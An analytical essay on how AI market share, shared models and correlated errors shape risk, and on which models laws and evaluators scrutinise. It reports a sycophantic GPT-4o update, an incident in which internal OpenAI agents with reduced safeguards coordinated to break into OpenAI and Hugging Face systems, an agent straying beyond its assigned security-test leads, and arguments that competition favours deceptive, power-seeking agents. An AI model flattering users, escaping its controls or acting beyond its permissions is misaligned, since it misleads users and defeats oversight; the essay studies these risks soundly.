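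Selection and transmission can also have opposite effects. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes how, in biology, selection often improves a trait while imperfect copying degrades it. The flattery example is the reverse, since selection makes the average worse and retraining improves it.

The equation doesn't show why System 3 grew. Its users may have enjoyed the flattery, or it may have been cheaper, or a phone maker may have made it the default. The selection term is the same in each case, but a developer that reduced the flattery would lose users only if they had come for it. The developer could test this by giving randomly chosen users a less flattering version and seeing whether they used it less.

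The calculation can also use shares of effective deployment instead of shares of use, so that flattery in a medical assistant counts for more than flattery in a poem generator.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before its release had liked it, and OpenAI launched it even though some of its own testers thought it felt slightly off.

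User approval favoured flattery here through decisions inside OpenAI rather than by moving customers between companies. Ratings helped decide which answers the model learned to give, and trial results helped decide whether the company released it. In a Price equation for the whole market, the update would count as transmission, because the same product changed while its share stayed about the same. Such transmission can have a large effect. If a system with half the market went from flattering in 10% of answers to 30%, the market average would rise by 10 points at once, whereas doubling System 3's use raised it by only 2.2 points.

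OpenAI corrected the problem by restoring an earlier version. Complaints probably mattered more than lost business, since few customers would have left in a few days. The correction also depended on OpenAI controlling every instance. If it had released the flattering version as open weights, anyone who liked it could have kept it and made derivatives.

The episode is weak evidence about what users want in the long run. A thumbs-up records how somebody felt about one answer, and the same person may later regret trusting it. But developers that train on ratings will tend to favour traits that please users at first, because ratings are plentiful and immediate, while evidence of regret is slow and hard to collect.

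### Does competition favour bad traits?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, differences in how successfully the variants reproduce, and inheritance. AI systems meet all three conditions because they differ from one another, some gain use while others lose it, and new versions resemble the models that developers based them on. Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to hand over more and more decisions to AI agents because organizations that hold back will lose to rivals. Agents that deceive people or gather power when this helps them succeed could then spread, even if nobody wanted those traits.

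Buyers and developers also select for reliability. A company can replace an assistant it catches lying about finished work, and a developer can decline to release a model that fails its tests. In the example above, if users had noticed the flattery and System 3's use had halved instead of doubling, the average would have fallen from 17% to 15.6% without any retraining. Developers also choose what to train for, so the process resembles dog breeding at least as much as evolution in the wild. But developers compete too, and Hendrycks argues that competition limits how careful they can be.

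OpenAI recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for being unreliable, even though the delay could have lost it customers. But buyers and developers don't always agree on which traits are undesirable. For example, the Pentagon regarded Claude's refusals as a defect, although Anthropic had meant them as a safeguard.

The outcome probably depends largely on whether the buyer can see the trait and suffers from it. An agent that deletes a customer's files will lose that customer. An assistant that gives plausible but wrong answers may keep its customers, because people seldom check the answers, and one that flatters may even gain users. Buyers also have little reason to reject a model that mainly harms other people, for example by writing misleading adverts that sell well. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for traits that are hidden, pleasant or harmful to others, while the appeal to reliability applies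 best to faults that quickly cost the buyer money.

Price, defaults and contracts can also spread a trait that nobody selected for. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash models gained share on OpenRouter in 2026 largely because they were cheap and capable enough, and their other traits spread with them. Undesirable traits can also become more common without any competition, as when someone accidentally weakens an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

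To test how much each of these processes matters, researchers would need to measure a trait such as flattery in every widely used version of a model, at regular intervals, and combine the results with each version's share of use. For closed models, developers would have to supply those shares. Researchers could then use the two terms of the Price equation to tell how much of the change in the average came from users moving between systems and how much from developers changing the systems.

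## How risk depends on scale of use and on shared models

The harm to expect from a system over some period is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × harm per failure

A failure here is a wrong output that somebody acts on, so the failure rate already excludes errors that people catch by checking. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the harm. Scale therefore matters most only when systems differ more in how much people use them than in the other two numbers. The table compares three invented systems.

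| | Uses a day | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | 100,000,000 | 1% | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| Rival assistant | 1,000,000 | 3% | $0.01 | $300 |
| Hospital dosing tool | 20,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $100,000 |

The rival assistant fails at three times the rate of the popular one but does 3% as much harm, because far fewer people use it. Scale is a good guide to total harm when systems do similar work. When the work differs, the stakes can matter more than scale. The dosing tool does ten times as much harm as the popular assistant with one five-thousandth of the uses.

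The formula also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. That is reasonable for wasted time but not for hospital software failures, because patients can go elsewhere if one hospital's software fails but not if every hospital's software fails on the same day.

### Failing together

Suppose ten organisations each face a 1% chance of error on a given case. They might all use one system, or they might use ten systems whose errors are independent.

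| | One shared system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one error | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all ten err | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |

Concentration leaves the average alone and changes the extremes. With a shared system, errors are rarer but arrive ten at a time.

Whether a shared system is worse than independent ones depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous errors. If it grows with the square of that number, the expected harm is 1 unit for the shared system and 0.109 for the independent ones, so sharing is about nine times as bad. But sharing is safer when a single error does all the damage, as it sometimes does. For example, if ten agencies hold copies of the same secret file and any one of them could leak it, the chance of a leak is 1% with a shared system and 9.6% with independent ones.

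### The effective number of systems

Most markets fall somewhere between one shared system and many independent ones. The effective number of systems is a quick measure of where a market falls in that range. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The 0.38 is also the chance that two uses picked at random rely on the same system.

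The measure treats any two systems with different names as unrelated, which can be badly wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

That pair was extreme, but some overlap is normal. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the answers matched on questions both got wrong. On Helm they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

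Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more, even across different companies and designs. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so comparing the models with random guessing makes their agreement look larger. The reason for the agreement hardly matters, though, to someone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

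Newer studies have also found shared errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Frontier models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate on that test.

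The effective number can take these correlations into account:

adjusted number = 1 / Σ (share of *i* × share of *j* × error correlation of *i* and *j*)

The sum covers every pair of systems, including each system paired with itself, which has a correlation of 1. If all the other correlations are 0, this gives the ordinary effective number. For the market with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a correlation of 0.77 between different systems makes the sum 0.38 + 0.77 × 0.62 = 0.86. The adjusted number is about 1.2, so the three systems offer little more variety than one. With a correlation of 0.2, a typical figure for people, the adjusted number would be 2.0.

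The correlation between models has to be measured on the task in question. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers deviated from a standard on 62 tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Most of the other models it compared had correlations of around 0.90 with each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had found a correlation of 0.74 between the same two developers' models. The two papers used different measures and model versions, so neither figure for Claude and Gemini refutes the other, but a hospital shouldn't assume that either applies to its own work.

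### Problems that defeat every model

Even correct pairwise correlations don't reveal how often all the systems fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, explains why with a simple model. Some fraction π of cases defeats every system, and on the rest each system errs independently with probability *a*. The chance that all *m* systems fail is

*P*(all fail) = π + (1 − π) × *a*ᵐ

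As *m* grows, the second term vanishes and π remains. If the ten organisations each use a different system with a 1% error rate, and all ten systems fail on the same one case in a thousand, the correlation between any two systems' errors is only about 0.1. But the rate at which all ten fail together is still 10¹⁷ times what it would be if the systems were independent, and adding another hundred systems wouldn't lower it.

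Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model got the same 17 wrong. That rate, 5.2%, is about two and a half times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. With only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Some of the 17 may also reflect mistakes in the answer key or the automatic marking, since an error in the key marks every correct answer wrong.

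How often every model failed depended heavily on the format of the questions. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong. In a large group of models, at least one will usually pick the right option, if only by luck. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often every model would fail in ordinary use, where there are no options to pick from.

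### How a better algorithm can lower welfare

Sharing a model can do harm even without an unusual failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms each hiring one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

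Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm that hires them. The firms' own evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The expected values of a firm's hire below come from one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
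|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both use it, and each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own evaluators. The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm's accuracy, but the firm that hires second loses more. The second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given a fresh opinion and might have spotted a good candidate whom the first firm's ranking undervalued.

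Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if two conditions hold, some algorithm will have this effect however accurate the firms' own evaluators are. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is worth more on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the ranking model used for the table, but not in some others. In one common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

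The loss in the table is about 0.5%, and it disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and stress that sharing an algorithm doesn't always do harm. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of the model, the best possible arrangement is never more than twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing for themselves. They call this reassuring, although it still allows a loss of half the total. This limit holds only if a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A system biased against some candidates can violate this condition, and the possible loss then has no fixed limit.

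### People whom every system rejects

For the candidates, the worry is that one system's mistake will follow them everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

homogenisation = observed rate of failure by every system / rate expected if failures were independent

A value above 1 means that the systems fail the same people more often than chance would. Models trained on the same data generally scored higher than models trained on separate samples. Building on the same base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared base model. A common origin is therefore a reason to check for shared failures, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

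Some of the same researchers later studied records of real decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The software recommended against 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendations, compared with about 3% if each application had independently had a 42% chance of being turned down. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got none, also more than chance would produce.

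The employers mostly used different models, but pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days, so the models scored each applicant on the same data. The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce, so they suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to screening by a single provider. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters made the invented applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers that share no software would also tend to reject the same people.

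Using different language models might not do much to stop firms from all rejecting the same applicants. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been independent, 0.3% would have got none, and if every firm had used the same model, 75% would have got none.

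These figures are weak evidence about unemployment, because a firm that wants to fill a post keeps going down its list of applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that rejection by one firm therefore needn't mean rejection by all, and that there is no reason to expect more variety among models to lower unemployment by much. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm in their simulation to one hire, the people who found jobs did best when all the firms used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from.

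This reply works where the number of places is fixed, but not for medical diagnosis, where missing one patient's tumour doesn't benefit anyone else. Even in hiring, a shared system can leave the same people out of work year after year, which is worse for them than occasional bad luck.

### The case for sharing a system

More people test a widely used system, so they find its faults sooner, and one repair can reach every user. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that improving a shared model or dataset has sweeping benefits.

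The advantage can be large. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses and users report 1% of the failures it causes. On average, it will cause 100 failures before anyone reports it, however popular the system is. With 10 million uses a day, those failures take 10 days to occur. If the repair takes another 5 days, the fault will cause 150 failures in total.

If the same use is split among 100 systems, each with a similar fault of its own, each system fails once every 10 days, and its fault is first reported after nearly three years on average. By then, the 100 systems will have caused about 10,000 failures in total. If developers replace every model after 200 days, before most of the faults are reported, the total is still close to 2,000.

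The calculation depends on people noticing the fault. If nobody reports it, the shared system and the 100 separate ones both cause 10 failures a day for as long as they run. Having many users therefore does little to help fix faults they don't notice, such as flattery or a hidden trait inherited from another model. It also doesn't help against a failure that strikes everywhere before anyone can respond, such as a bad update to software that acts without supervision. Downloaded copies also stay faulty unless their users install the repair.

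On balance, sharing a system looks safer for frequent, visible faults that developers can repair quickly. Using different systems is more valuable when failures are hidden or sudden, or when an organisation needs a working alternative on the day its main system fails. The alternative helps only if it doesn't fail on the same cases, so the organisation should test both systems on its own hardest cases before relying on the alternative.

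### An attack by a model with no customers

Some of the most serious failures come from systems with no market share. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

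Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's figures as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents ran on a few related models and coordinated with one another, so their failures weren't independent, and the incident is closer to the shared column of the table for ten organisations than to the independent one.

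Nobody could have inferred this risk from market share, because the main model had no customers. The expected-harm formula can still account for it, because the footprint includes internal use. The risk enters the formula as a small number of uses with a very large harm per failure.

Tests could reasonably be left out of the footprint, however. Developers run them to provoke failures where they will do no damage, and counting each test as a deployment would make the most careful developer look the most dangerous. But the damage in July reached another company, as damage from a product on sale might have.

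It is better to count tests and weight each one by what the system could affect if its controls failed. A test on a computer with no connection to anything else would then count for almost nothing. A test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 million of damage would have an expected harm of $10,000, as much as the popular assistant causes in a day with 100 million uses. One incident is far too little evidence to estimate the real probability. Developers could improve the estimate by recording how many such tests they run, what each system could reach, and how often one got past its controls. Outsiders can't do this because the published statistics leave out internal use.

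## Which systems receive safety attention

Most laws on advanced AI select models by how much computing was used to train them, and government evaluators tend to test the models they think are most capable. A cheap model with many users can therefore get less scrutiny than a larger one that few people use. The European Union also has two rules based on reach, but neither works well for open-weight models.

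### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter, three times as many as producing one, so a common estimate is

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must address the risk of large-scale harm, for example from chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

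California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes both the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

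By the formula, a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-R1, would cross the European threshold after about 45 trillion training tokens and the Californian one after 450 trillion. A model with 10 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to cross the European threshold and 1.7 quadrillion to cross the Californian one. The small Qwen models that account for so many downloads on Hugging Face are almost certainly below both thresholds.

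More use doesn't bring a model closer to either threshold, because inference doesn't count toward them. If a model with 37 billion active parameters processed 100 trillion tokens a week without reusing stored results, inference would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a week. Two weeks of inference would use more computing than a training run needs to trigger the AI Act.

Compute thresholds have advantages. A developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply, and nobody has to measure the market. The thresholds also cover models with no customers. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally, and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. But they must report a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report its internal models' attack on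 Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Developer revenue

The $500 million revenue test in California and Illinois applies only to developers that already exceed the compute threshold. In California, any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

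Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two tests. New York's law uses the same figures but covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and how good its internal controls were. A developer could pass such an audit without anyone outside the company testing its model.

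Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped an audit requirement and excluded models below the compute threshold. In the final law, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

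A revenue test can miss a widely used model because the model is cheap. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of November. At one cent per million tokens, which is more than customers pay on average for input, that would have brought in $1 million. A year at that rate would bring in $52 million, about a tenth of the threshold, and dozens of hosting companies would share it. DeepSeek's revenue must be higher than its part of that sum, because output tokens cost more and it also sells access elsewhere. Still, the developer of the most used model on OpenRouter could earn too little to meet the threshold. Conversely, Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, but its small Qwen models are trained with too little computing to qualify.

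### Reach

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission can also designate a model for the AI Act's extra duties if its capabilities or impact match those of models with high-impact capabilities, and the number of business and end users is among the factors it considers. Annex XIII of the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number doesn't trigger the extra duties by itself, because the Commission also weighs factors such as the model's training data, autonomy and access to tools.

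Registered users of a closed model are easy to count because a company needs an account with the developer or one of its partners to use it. But a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may never register with the developer, and a company that uses a hosting service registers with that service instead. An open-weight model could therefore run in 100,000 European companies even if its developer had fewer than 10,000 registered business users.

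The other European rule is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, which places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*.

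OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental health, elections and public security (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). It could face fines if it doesn't (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). These duties are much better suited than a compute threshold to problems that come from mass use, such as a chatbot that flatters vulnerable people.

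The DSA covers services, so ChatGPT's designation doesn't extend to every product that contains an OpenAI model. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can send people to websites (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The Commission has said that the DSA could cover an AI model built into an already designated service. Google Search is a designated service, so the DSA probably covers AI Overviews.

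| Rule | What triggers it | Heavily used systems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, presumption | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Small models, such as Qwen's |
| AI Act, designation | A Commission decision, with reach presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Open-weight models that companies download or use through hosts |
| California SB 53, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Any popular model below that threshold |
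| SB 53 and Illinois SB 315, duties for large developers | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Popular models from developers with little revenue, and small models from rich ones |
| DSA | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Models that reach people through many smaller products |

Incidents also draw regulators' attention. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies had disclosed incidents themselves. If regulators question only the companies that disclose incidents, they will learn most about the developers that are already the most open.

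### Who gets tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, DeepSeek's most capable model at the time, in April 2026, the month of its release. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. (CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency.)

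The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI finds a widening one. The tests measured V4 Pro's capabilities, not how often it misleads people who ask about a medicine.

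In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 within weeks of its release. One test measured how often models could build a complete attack from a known software vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

METR, whose staff investigated the July attack, measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could examine models that have no customers, which outsiders can't do, but they won't help anyone learn more about DeepSeek or Qwen.

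The table lists the four models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, based on figures from Yicai Global, and the independent safety tests of each. Together they processed 49% of the platform's tokens.

| Model | Tokens that week | Share | Independent safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | 65 trillion | 31% | None found, unless A Security tested this version |
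| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 15.4 trillion | 7% | One cybersecurity test by A Security, possibly of the newer version |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.2 trillion | 6% | None found |
| Tencent Hunyuan Hy4 flash | 10.2 trillion | 5% | None found |

Unpublished tests of V4.1 Flash may exist, as may Chinese tests that are little known abroad. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, but that is a different model from either version of V4.1 Flash.

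A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security software, built web applications with hidden vulnerabilities and had seven models look for them using the company's own attack software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Z.ai's GLM 5.3, a relative of GLM-5.3-Flash, found 86%. The test included no Anthropic model.

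V4.1 Flash also strayed from its instructions the most, reporting findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. This is a small result from one company's software, but buyers of a cheap agent need this kind of evidence because an agent that strays during a security test might attack a system it has no permission to touch.

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a company ethics committee oversees it. The policy may improve DeepSeek's internal testing, but outsiders still can't check the results.

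The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy, that much of their use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security. The committee wants to reduce American dependence on these models, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the lack of published tests supports its case for more scrutiny.

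Procurement is one way to link testing to use. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help GSA evaluate models when the government buys them for USAi, the federal platform that gives agencies access to AI. Models that civil servants are about to depend on would then be tested regardless of how much computing was used to build them.

### The models in safety papers

No one appears to have recently counted which models academic safety papers study. Individual papers suggest that convenience matters a good deal. Tang and colleagues traced hidden traits through Pythia-160M, a tiny model with almost no commercial use. Pythia suits this work because its makers published its training data and many intermediate versions, and a small laboratory can afford to retrain it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in 2026, included GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

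Studying an unpopular model is reasonable if the aim is to understand a mechanism. Someone then has to check that the mechanism occurs in the models people use. That work is less original and probably harder to publish. Research on Qwen, such as part of Cloud and colleagues' work on inherited traits, may match actual use fairly well because small Qwen models lead in downloads and derivatives.

Researchers could easily list the models in a year's safety papers and divide each model's share of papers by its share of use. A model that appeared in 30% of papers but processed 3% of tokens would have a ratio of 10, and a popular model that no paper tested would score zero. The ratios would depend on how researchers measured use. Llama would look overstudied if they used OpenRouter's token counts, and less so if they used downloads.

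### The argument for following use

Evaluators are scarce, and a month spent on one system is a month not spent on another. The value of examining a system depends on the harm it would prevent:

value of attention = uses × preventable failures per use × harm per failure

An evaluator will usually prevent more harm by testing a popular system that few people have tested than by retesting a well-studied one. After thorough testing, fewer failures remain that someone would fix or block if an evaluation revealed them.

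The next table applies this to three invented systems. A is a popular assistant that many people have tested, B is a cheap model that few people have tested, and C is a developer's internal research model.

| | Uses | Preventable failures per million uses | Harm per failure | Value of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 million | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| B | 200 million | 10 | 1 | 2,000 |
| C | 0.1 million | 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

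System B deserves twice as much attention as system A, although A has five times as many uses. System C ranks first because a single failure is assumed to do 100,000 units of harm. If a failure would do only 1,000 units, C's value would fall to 100 and it would rank last. C ranks above B only if a failure would do more than 20,000 units of harm.

C is used too little for anyone to determine the right figure for it from experience. At one failure per million uses, C's 100,000 uses would produce an average of 0.1 failures per period, so ten periods would probably bring only about one. A and B would have had thousands of failures in one period, which is plenty to learn from.

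The time an evaluation takes also matters. If examining C takes 20 weeks and examining B takes two, then even with the higher harm figure, C is worth 500 units per week of evaluation and B is worth 1,000.

The failure rates of A and B are also harder to measure than they appear in the table. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator needs about 3 million trials without a failure. At 1,000 input tokens per trial, the input alone would cost about $30 at one cent per million tokens, or $12,000 at the $4 list price of Claude Opus 5.5. But checking the answers by hand, at ten seconds each, would take more than 8,000 hours. Evaluators who want to prioritise systems by use therefore need reports from the organisations that run them, as well as their own tests.

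### Rare disasters

Some people will object that capability should decide which systems receive safety attention, because only a very capable model can do extreme harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that can give a terrorist expert-level help with a biological weapon is dangerous even if it has only a thousand users.

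This is a good reason not to rank systems by use alone. The formula includes harm per failure, but it can't rank C reliably when plausible figures for that harm differ by a factor of 100. It would be sensible to reserve part of the testing for the most capable models, including internal ones, and divide the rest by use. Choosing the size of the reserve requires a judgement about risks that nobody has measured well.

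Dangerous abilities also spread beyond the frontier. If CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is about right, an ability that evaluators find in a closed model in spring could appear in an open-weight one by winter. Frontier tests therefore help evaluators decide what to look for in the popular models that follow. A Security's results suggest that a cheap, heavily used model may already match several closed ones in at least one kind of hacking.

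### Keeping up with the market

Leading models change so quickly that an evaluation lasting six months could easily describe one that most people have stopped using.

Legal procedures are slower still. OpenAI reported 120 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025, but ChatGPT's designation came ten months later. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, once the Commission has designated a model as a systemic risk, its developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

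The delay matters less when a rule covers a service rather than a particular model. ChatGPT remains designated even if OpenAI changes the model behind it, so the same duties continue to apply.

*Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of important Chinese models within 72 hours of their release, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an agent into following the attacker's instructions. Three days is enough to run automated tests for these problems, but far too little to study how a hospital's staff use a model.

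CAISI's work on V4 Pro and Kimi K3 shows that evaluators can already complete a first assessment within weeks. They could run the same automated tests on every new version whose share of use exceeds some threshold, and save longer studies for problems that persist across several versions of a developer's models. Developers might train their models to pass a fixed set of tests, so evaluators would have to keep some of the tests secret and change those regularly.

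### Where users go next

Scrutiny could also do harm by driving people to systems that nobody has examined. Suppose an evaluation of A leads its developer to halve the failure rate, but the new safeguards block so many harmless requests that 10% of use moves to an untested system with 20 failures per million uses. The total was 1,000 failures before the evaluation. Afterward it is

900 × 0.5 + 100 × 20 = 2,450

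The evaluation more than doubled the number of failures, even though A itself is safer. The evaluation would have reduced the number if the untested system had failed fewer than 5.5 times per million uses.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do block some harmless coding requests, so the harm to users is real. But the harm in the example comes from the safeguards, and an evaluation doesn't have to lead to new safeguards. An evaluator could publish how often A and its main rivals fail, which would give customers a reason to choose the safer system.

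Testing the most widely used systems also corrects this problem over time. If A's customers moved to an untested system, that system's share would rise and evaluators would test it next. Under a compute threshold, the move wouldn't change which systems are tested. The correction only works if evaluators can see where people have gone, and the published counts often don't show this.

### One test for many models

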